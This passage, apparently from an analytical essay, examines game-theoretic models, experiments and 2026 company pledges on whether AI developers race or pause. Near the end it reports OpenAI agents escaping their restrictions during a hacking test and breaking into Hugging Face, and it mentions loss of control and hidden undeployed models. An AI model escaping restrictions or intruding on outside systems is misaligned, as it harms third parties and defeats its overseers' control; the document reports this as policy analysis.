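
The second row reflects dangers such as AI that escapes control, a preventive war to stop a rival's project, and less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. The third row reflects doubt that AGI would let its owner dominate a rival who is only slightly behind, especially since rivals can steal or sabotage AI systems.

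Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use only the order of the payoffs, so the values of g and ℓ are illustrative. With these values, the critical discount factor falls with each step, from 0.5 to one-third and then to 0. In the last row the game is a stag hunt, and even in a one-shot game a state does better by holding back if it thinks the other is at least one-third likely to do the same.

The conclusion depends heavily on the last step. With the payoffs in the third row, a state gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races, so the slightest doubt about the rival is a reason to race. The last step changes this by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which assumes that states can already reach useful agreements or deter each other. The game can also become a stag hunt without this assumption, because a state that races alone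 may lose control of what it builds. If that risk brings its payoff below 3, mutual restraint is better than racing alone, even without an agreement.

It also matters whether a state fears catastrophe more than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when one game becomes another. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Pausing is slower but safe, while racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. A safe win is worth 1, and in a catastrophe both states lose C. If the states are equally matched and make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. In one version, a state that races while its rival pauses has an 82 percent chance.

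Their formulas give these ranges for C when the rivals are level:

| | Each races whatever the other does | Stag hunt | Each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent of the prize | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, but the result is harder to predict | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

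In a winner-takes-all contest between evenly matched rivals, a state should race if it thinks catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, but may hold back if it thinks catastrophe is three times as bad. The choices change when one side is well ahead. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning when both race or both pause, and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good (C = 2), the leader pauses whatever its rival does, while the rival races to overtake it.

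The 15 percent risk comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. Pausing in this model differs from what most people mean by a moratorium, because one of the two states still builds superintelligence, but more slowly and without risk. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states would make a series of choices instead of one.

### Whether repetition helps

Two studies conclude that meeting repeatedly would not help the rivals cooperate, although the folk theorem suggests it could if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026) models the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for Rand. Cooperation by both would bring the most economic growth, but when they play once, each sabotages the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first, and finds that each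 makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation may become possible when he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

In a race, repetition can increase the temptation to defect as well as the threat of punishment, so it can make cooperation harder. The folk theorem assumes that players face the same game, with the same payoffs, in every round. In a race, a player who gets ahead in one round starts the next from a stronger position, and a longer game gives that player more time to benefit from an early lead.

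In the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that repeated play sustains cooperation only if players are patient, the game never ends and all actions are perfectly observable, and that AI development doesn't meet these conditions. This overstates what cooperation needs. In Green and Porter's model, a cartel survives even though its firms observe one another poorly, and players can cooperate in a game that ends if its last round has more than one equilibrium. Dasdan is right that hidden development makes restraint harder, but how much harder depends on how long it stays hidden.

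He also assumes that racing is better whatever the others do, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. His evidence is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But those countries were already at war, so they are a poor guide to how rivals would act if a race might end in disaster for all of them.

### A decisive win as the end of the game

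A more serious objection to relying on repetition is that a decisive win would end the game. Grim trigger cannot deter a state that has gained a decisive strategic advantage, because its rival can no longer punish it. Axelrod and Keohane made a similar point about surprise attacks.

Suppose a defection has a probability q of being decisive before the other side can respond. If it is, the defector gets D in every later round, on the scale where mutual cooperation pays 1. If it isn't, both sides defect from then on and get 0. Cooperating is at least as good if

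1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g + qDδ/(1 − δ)

which, if qD is less than 1, rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(1 + g − qD)

With g = 1 and a winner who gets five times the cooperative payoff forever, the critical discount factor rises quickly with q:

| Chance that a defection is decisive | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 15% | 0.80 |
| 20% or more | none |

Once qD reaches 1, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. A more patient player gives more weight to the cooperation it would lose by defecting, but also to the permanent winnings it could gain. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, more patience makes grim trigger a stronger deterrent.

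The argument holds only if both q and D are fairly large, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to doubt that they are. AI may advance in small steps, so a state might need to be many steps ahead before it could dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Catching up may also be easier than leading, partly because a rival can train its own models on a leader's outputs. AI that speeds up its own development could produce a larger lead, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control of the winner's AI. In the example, if the winner had a 40 percent chance of losing everything that way, D would fall from 5 to 3. Sufficiently patient players could then cooperate at any q below a third.

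States might also find a way to punish a defector before it wins. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or attack any project that gets close. In the model, this reduces q. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats could work for a time but not permanently, since better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers manage without huge data centres that are easy to target. The threats could also lead to war if one side wrongly believes the other has broken the rules.

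The objection also assumes that the last stage of the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a reckless final sprint would probably destroy both sides, the last stage is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium even without future dealings. Cooperation then need not unravel when both sides know the finishing date.

The Anh Han and co-authors modelled developers who choose repeatedly whether to take safety precautions. They found that reciprocity can sustain precautions when the prize is distant but not when it is near. In a simple example, two developers each earn 1 a round while both take precautions and 0 while neither does. The first to finish wins a prize of 40, which they split if they finish together. A developer who skips precautions gets 2 at once and a lead that the other can't recover, so it wins the whole prize but earns nothing more along the way. Its total is 42, whereas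 a developer earns 20 plus 1 for each round if both take precautions throughout, so skipping them is more profitable when fewer than 22 rounds remain.

With 50 rounds left, reciprocating until the end brings 50 + 20 = 70, compared with 42 for defecting now. With ten rounds left, it brings only 30. Defecting is better when fewer than 22 rounds remain. If both developers know when the prize will arrive, they will foresee this, and cooperation will unravel from that point back to the start. If they don't know, news that the prize is closer than they thought could still have much the same effect as the coming thaw had on the railroads' cartel.

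### Stopping for good

The models described so far fix the payoffs in advance. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, let profits and risk change as the technology advances. Two firms develop AI at the same speed until one stops, and a firm that stops can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is developing, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The risk ends once both have stopped, as it would if disaster struck only when the technology crossed an unknown threshold.

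Suppose a firm's rival has stopped developing its AI. Developing a little further would raise all the firm's future profits by 3 percent but carry a 2 percent chance of losing them all. The firm should continue, but if the chance of that loss were 4 percent, it should stop. The discount rate doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits.

Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find a limit on how far two firms will go. If two equally advanced firms each wrongly believed the other was about to stop, each would overestimate the profit from going on, because it would ignore its rival's further progress. Each would still stop once the risk outweighed the gain. Two rational firms never go beyond this point if each sees at once when the other stops. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too, so neither has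 reason to carry on.

Competition can still take firms well past the point where they would otherwise stop. In one numerical example, the limit is 1.0 units of development if the firms always split the market equally and 3.5 if market share depends on who is ahead.

If it takes time to see that a firm has stopped, that firm's rival keeps improving and takes its profits, and the rival's development keeps the risk of disaster alive. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of β, the risk of disaster is a constant λ, larger than α, and the discount rate is r. In this case both firms would do best to stop at once. But racing forever is also an equilibrium if the average time to detect a stop is longer than

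(λ − α + β)/(rα)

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, λ is 1 and r is 0.1, so the limit on the detection delay is 15 units of time. If the firms are twice as impatient, the limit is 7.5. If detection takes longer than the limit, two rational firms can end up racing until disaster strikes. If it takes less time, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, so they may keep racing for a while. Faster detection reduces how far they overshoot.

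### Three zones of trust

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever the risk. A firm whose leaders dismissed the danger would behave this way. How much trust the firms need depends on the risk and the speed of detection. In the same example, with an average delay of two units of time, there are three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
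|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once or race forever |
| Above about 17% | Two rational firms are unlikely to race forever (at most 4% if each is 50% likely to be rational) |

At intermediate levels of trust, a firm will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first. With more trust, it is willing to stop first.

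These low thresholds come from an example in which development is extremely dangerous, with a 63 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time. If λ is 0.6 instead of 1, the middle zone disappears, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless the rival is at least 38 percent likely to be rational.

Faster detection can also make cooperation harder. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for proof instead of stopping at the agreed time. At 8 percent trust, the firms can agree to stop together if detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3, they can't, because waiting is too attractive. If it takes less than 0.6, a firm will stop first because a rational rival will quickly follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement, and a larger improvement could make it possible again.

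In this model, rational firms that would gladly stop together can still end up racing because the other player might never cooperate. Doubt has the opposite effect in Kreps and colleagues' model, where a small chance that the other player reciprocates can sustain cooperation.

Stopping may also leave some of the danger in place. Suppose another year of development would permanently add one percentage point to the yearly risk of disaster. With a discount rate of 5 percent and an existing risk of 5 percent a year, a firm will stop if that year raises profits by less than 10 percent. If the existing risk is 15 percent, the firm will continue until the gain falls below 5 percent, because it has a shorter expected future to protect. In this version the discount rate does matter, and patient firms stop sooner.

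### Keeping pace with safety work

In practice, a firm that pauses can usually start again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a full pause to full speed, while safety work advances at a steady speed s, between 0 and 1. There is no risk unless a firm gets ahead of the safety work. Both firms then face a risk of disaster until safety catches up, even if development has paused.

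A firm that paces develops at speed s once the technology has reached the limit of what is safe. A firm's profit again grows with its own progress at a rate of α and falls with its rival's at a rate of β. If α = 2, β = 1, s = 0.5 and the discount rate r is 3, profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1 when both firms race and at half that rate when both pace.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the safe limit, and being ahead of safety carries a constant risk λ. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth

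1/(r − s(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4

and racing forever is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ)

Pacing is at least as good as racing if λ ≥ (1 − s)(α − β), a cutoff of 0.5 here. If λ is below this cutoff, permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium, because a firm can get at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does.

There is a higher cutoff for a firm whose rival always races. By slowing to the speed of safety work, a leader gives up profit growth at a rate of (1 − s)α but avoids the risk while it remains in front. If λ is above (1 − s)α, which is 1.0 here, slowing down for a while pays even if the rival never does:

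| Risk λ while ahead of safety | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing (always racing is no longer an equilibrium) |

The table shows Markov perfect equilibria, in which firms respond only to the current state of the technology, not to how it came about. The middle row resembles a stag hunt. At a λ of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing 0.345, so both firms would rather pace together, but neither wants to slow down alone.

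The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is a decade, the cutoffs are about a 5 and a 10 percent chance of disaster a year, and δ is about 0.74 a year. If profits grow faster, the risk has to be higher before firms will pace. Faster safety work lowers the cutoffs, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. At s = 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2.

Firms that respond to past behaviour can use grim trigger, in which they pace until one departs from the agreed path and then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, provided λ never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if it is worth at least as much as racing, which gives the same lower cutoff of 0.5. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, future cooperation must also outweigh the one-round gain from defecting. A firm that speeds up in this model gets no such gain, because its rival sees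 it immediately and speeds up too.

### What patience changes

The discount rate appears in the value of both pacing and racing and cancels out in a comparison of the two. Under constant risk, patient and impatient firms therefore have the same two cutoffs.

This isn't true if risk grows as firms get further ahead of safety. A race is then fairly safe at first and becomes more dangerous later, so a patient firm has more to fear from it. Fudenberg and Koh measure this with the effective hazard, the constant risk that would make racing worth the same. The table keeps α, β and s as they were but makes risk proportional to the distance ahead of safety, at a level that gives an effective hazard of 0.9 when r is 3:

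| Discount rate per decade | Equivalent δ per year | Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 1.26 | Pacing |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.90 | Racing or pacing |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.53 | Racing or pacing |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.47 | Racing |

Patience also matters under constant risk if firms are already ahead of safety, because they must then pause and live with the risk until safety catches up. With λ = 0.75 and a δ of 0.74, two firms level in the race will pause only if the wait is no longer than about ten months, and will otherwise keep racing. With a δ of 0.86, they will wait up to two years.

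However, more patience doesn't always mean less risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that if r + λ is below α, both firms can do better than steady pacing by taking turns developing ahead of safety. Only fairly patient firms can rely on this, because the firm that waits has to trust that its turn will come.

### Models that stay inside the company

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between developing a model and deploying it. Before deployment, a new model earns nothing, carries no risk and is hidden from rivals. A firm that secretly races can therefore build up a lead of (1 − s)L before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

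If the risk is constant and lies between the two cutoffs, the longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium satisfies

e^(−(r − α + sβ + λ)L) = ((1 − s)α − λ)(r − α + β + λ) / ((1 − s)β(r − s(α − β)))

With the same numbers as before and a decade as the unit of time, this gives:

| Risk λ | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 11 months |
| 0.75 | 2.7 years |
| 0.9 | 6.1 years |
| 1.0 or more | any lag |

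With the lag, the discount rate matters again, even under constant risk. At a λ of 0.75, the limit is 1.2 years if δ is 0.55, 2.7 years if δ is 0.74, and 6.3 years if δ is 0.86. If profits, risk and discounting all run at ten times these rates, the 2.7-year limit falls to 14 weeks.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators track their internal progress, which would shorten or remove the lag. Their assumption that undeployed models are harmless probably makes the limits too strict. If a secret model could cause a disaster, a firm would have more to fear from building one.

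### Testing the assumptions

Both of these models have two firms. The limit in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more firms if each sees immediately when another stops. If each additional rival lowers a firm's profit at the same rate of 0.5, with α = 2 and s = 0.5, the lower cutoff for pacing is 0.75 for two firms, 0.5 for three and 0.25 for four, because a race against more rivals brings less profit growth. The upper cutoff stays at 1.0. In this extension, pacing becomes possible at lower levels of risk, but racing remains an equilibrium too, and each firm has to trust more rivals. Based on earlier work on AI races, Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder.

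Firms in the models also know the risk and agree on it, but real developers don't. Suppose that λ is constant and one firm believes it is 0.9, while its rival believes it is 0.4. The rival values racing at 1/2.4 = 0.42 and pacing at 0.4, so it races. The first firm would prefer that both pace, but against a rival that always races it does better to race too, because 0.9 is below the upper cutoff. The more optimistic firm thus determines what both do, much as the less patient partner determines whether an agreement with fixed payoffs lasts.

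The disaster ends both firms' profits, which gives each a reason to care about the other's safety. If a firm expected half of all disasters to leave it unharmed, a λ of 0.9 would count as only 0.45 for that firm, and it would race. The firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the harm to everyone else.

In both models, a firm that gets ahead earns more, but its rival stays in business and can keep responding. If a small lead would soon become permanent control, we should expect less restraint than these results suggest, for the reason given by the formula with q and D.

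Finally, the firms in both models discount the future at the same rate. Suppose instead that one firm has a δ of 0.86 and the other 0.5, and risk grows with the distance ahead of safety, as in the table on patience. The impatient firm prefers racing to permanent pacing, so its rival can't deter it by threatening to race. A patient cartel member can keep an impatient one in the agreement by giving up part of its market share, but the firms in these models have no way to compensate each other.

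## Experiments with a simulated AI race

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of participants act as companies racing to develop a technology, to see how people behave under similar pressure. Han also co-wrote the earlier model in which reciprocity sustains precautions only while the prize is distant.

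### The rules

In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, risk and position. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. This gives an average of nine rounds, although participants were mistakenly told in the instructions to expect ten.

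Each round paid a small amount, in units worth two pence:

| | Other side safe | Other side unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player further ahead at the end won 100, or each player got 50 if they tied. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser kept their earnings from each round and faced no risk of a setback.

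### From one round to the whole race

A single round of this game is what game theorists call Deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. As in a prisoner's dilemma, unsafe development gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but here two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get only 1 each. The temptation gain g has no useful meaning in this game because it is measured against the gain from mutual restraint, and there is none.

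The dilemma comes from the risk of a setback at the end. Two players who always choose safe development tie, so each expects 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds, or 59 in total. Two who always choose unsafe development each expect 50 + 18 = 68, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Mutual safety is therefore better when the maximum risk is above 1 − 59/68, or about 13 percent.

The table shows what a player expects if both players choose once and for all between the two. The experiment did not include the 30 percent row:

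| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 59 | 48 | 85 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | Stag hunt |

On this simple view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 percent, and none of the three groups was in that range. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player does better by staying safe if the other player is at least 68 percent likely to do the same. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, that threshold falls to 3 percent.

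But players could change course during the race, which restores the temptation to play unsafe. Against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected total from 59 to about 99. Fernández Domingos and Han show that always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of their three risk levels. A player who starts safe and then copies the other's last move is harder to exploit than one who always plays safe.

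The rules can also make losing pay better than winning when the risk is high. Suppose one player always chooses unsafe development and the other does so from the second round on. The second player finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17, while the winner expects only about 12 at a maximum risk of 90 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, a disaster ends both firms' profits. The experiment can show how people weigh a danger to themselves against the wish to win, but not how they would treat a danger to everyone.

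### What people did

Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant played one race.

The experimenters preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but from the second round on, both groups chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by each participant's choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but these attitudes made no detectable difference.

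The experimenters added the 10 percent group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Its members chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. The difference between the groups is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and it disappears in an analysis that controls for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

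People responded weakly to the risk, much as beginners respond weakly to the length of an ordinary repeated game. The participants had no earlier races to learn from, and an AI company may have none either if the real race happens only once.

The clearest pattern was that players whose opponent had just chosen unsafe development had roughly twice the odds of choosing it themselves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this kind of copying can sustain cooperation, but here it also spread unsafe play between players. In a second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from two incautious people happening to be paired.

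### How much falling behind mattered

The paper's title is based on a weaker result. After both players chose safe development in a round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development when level would have a 57 percent chance when one step behind. The effect is plausible because earlier contest experiments also found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win.

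However, this effect is barely statistically significant, and only in one version of the analysis. Simpler versions give a nonsignificant effect in the opposite direction. The estimates also depend on what the players did in the previous round. When both had chosen unsafe development, players who were ahead appear slightly more likely to choose it again.

A player's position in the race also depends partly on earlier choices. Players fall behind by playing safe more often than their rivals, so those who trail are mostly cautious people with reckless opponents. To separate the effect of trailing from the effect of being cautious, an experimenter would have to put some players behind at random. Fernández Domingos and Han call these findings exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect. The experiment makes it reasonable to look for the same reaction in companies that trail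 their rivals, but it is not strong evidence that they react this way.

### A race of one length

Every pair faced the same minimum of five rounds and the same 20 percent chance of ending afterwards. Some races lasted longer by chance, but the players couldn't know this in advance, so the experiment can't show whether people who expect a longer race develop more safely.

A version that changed only the number of rounds would be hard to interpret, because two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones in every round. If a race has N expected rounds, mutual safety beats mutual unsafe play only when the maximum risk is above N/(50 + 2N). This threshold is 13 percent for nine rounds, 22 percent for twenty and 33 percent for fifty. A longer race would give players more time to respond to each other, but it would also make mutual unsafe play more attractive. An experimenter would need round payoffs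 that are no higher for two unsafe players than for two safe ones to isolate the effect of expected future rounds.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. Each model played 30 races against copies of itself, with the same rule for ending the race.

Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They also responded to risk in very different ways. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices for some of them, along with a prediction from a model by Fernández Domingos and Han in which strategies that earn more spread through a population:

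| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction when earnings strongly affect which strategies spread | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

Neither the people nor these language models made the sharp switch to safety that the theory predicts. The population model fits the human data best when earnings only weakly influence which strategies spread, which limits how much the model can explain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came closer to the predicted switch, playing unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

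GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but chose its moves differently. Pham and colleagues found that the opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice but was little help in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. People also varied much more among themselves. When the researchers sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play, people's races fell into all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three, all mostly safe. A simulation that used copies of one model to stand in for several companies would therefore probably understate how differently those companies might behave.

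It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. Showing it the payoffs and risk of each choice in the current round raised its rate of unsafe play from 52 to 61 percent, although the game was the same. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the race better, but this test can't show that.

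The wording of the instructions mattered even more. Telling a model that its company's leader was very fond of risk, rather than very averse to it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with unsafe play. The experiment thus offers little evidence about how the leaders of AI companies would act. It is more relevant to what might happen if they let AI agents make such decisions, since the agents' caution could depend heavily on the wording of their instructions.

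The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs and instructions also changed, so this is not a clean test of whether more rivals make a race more dangerous.

### Role-playing the race

A third approach studies a richer situation but gives up control over the payoffs. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies over several turns, each representing about two years. They can negotiate, spy, attack, regulate and invest in AI, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) summarises what three facilitators observed in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

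Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and they often defected from those agreements. The facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research capacity did not comply. Teams often began serious talks only near the end, and hasty agreements often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first.

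This resembles the unravelling that theory predicts near a known last round, but the format may have contributed to it. Players knew that the session would end soon and that nothing they did could hurt them later. Real governments expect to keep dealing with each other after the first very advanced AI appears, unless it gives one of them permanent control.

The games also included an American presidential election every second turn. The facilitators found that a change of party, especially from Democrat to Republican, often broke earlier commitments and made other teams less willing to rely on agreements. This fits the idea that a partner's promises are worth less if a successor may drop them. But the rules of the game imposed the elections, and the players decided how a new president would behave. The facilitators add that even American players were not good at switching quickly between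 playing presidents of different parties. The result is better evidence of what the players expected from American politics than of how presidents would treat an AI agreement.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait, even though many players worked in AI or were training to, and often knew the risks well. Ignorance of the danger is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the game rewards teams for reaching their goals, and players are not harmed if their decisions lead to disaster in the game. Four of the 43 games were for groups from AI companies, but their staff were not risking their jobs or lives either.

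The evidence is also fairly loose. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the study. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, often with an interest in AI risk, so their portrayal of the Chinese government may reflect their own views more than Beijing's. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The games are useful for finding ways an agreement might fail, but they can't show how likely each failure is.

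Games ended best when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict ways to verify compliance. Some teams also paused development before reaching the most advanced AI, which often prevented a catastrophe. The benefit of verification is partly built into the rules, because the facilitators made defection harder when teams put more effort into checking on one another.

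## AI companies: pledges to slow down and the horizons of their leaders

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if every other company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said there that he would also like more time but saw no way to enforce an agreement with China. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the race would be between companies like his and Hassabis's, and he was confident that the two of them could work it out.

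A company gives up nothing by offering to pause if everyone else does. A leader who prefers a joint pause to a race will make that offer, but so will one who prefers to race and expects the others to refuse. Rivals therefore learn more from what the company does before anyone else has agreed to anything than from the offer.

### Offers that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, a clear leader can pause while its rival races. But such leads may be rare. Amodei has written that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to his proposals.

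In the same months, Anthropic held back its Mythos model on its own. Amodei later wrote that the company had kept it from release between February and June, and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months by doing so. His own estimate is the only evidence of how much it gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, discusses this decision alongside Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. The blogger objects that Anthropic would never have to keep such a pledge, because at least one rival will always refuse.

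In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people have signed. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not promise to slow down themselves.

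John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge could help a lot if the companies are in a stag hunt, but much less if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis went further that month by proposing a standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

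### Slowing down alone

Also in July, OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard reports that OpenAI then temporarily slowed the scaling of its models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. It didn't make the slowdown conditional on what its rivals did.

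In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever its rivals did. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would need the cooperation of the other companies in democratic countries, and the third would need that of governments, including China's.

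The replies came quickly and differed in what they committed anyone to:

- Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed that companies should pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators.
- Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and linked it to his standards body.
- Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.
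- Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, told the companies to police themselves without a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns.

Musk's version would leave the hardest problem unsolved, because companies could continue research and withhold the results, building hidden leads in undeployed models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a lead can make pacing unravel.

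In late September, after further incidents with its agents, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that this had hurt the company's competitive position. The pause is evidence that a company may slow down alone when it fears what its own systems will do. But OpenAI had to repair its security in any case, so the pause is weak evidence of how long it would hold back to protect other people.

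Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. The terms mostly concern supervision rather than speed. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because the deadlines are shared, no company has to pay for an auditor alone. The accord has no penalty for missing them.

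### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

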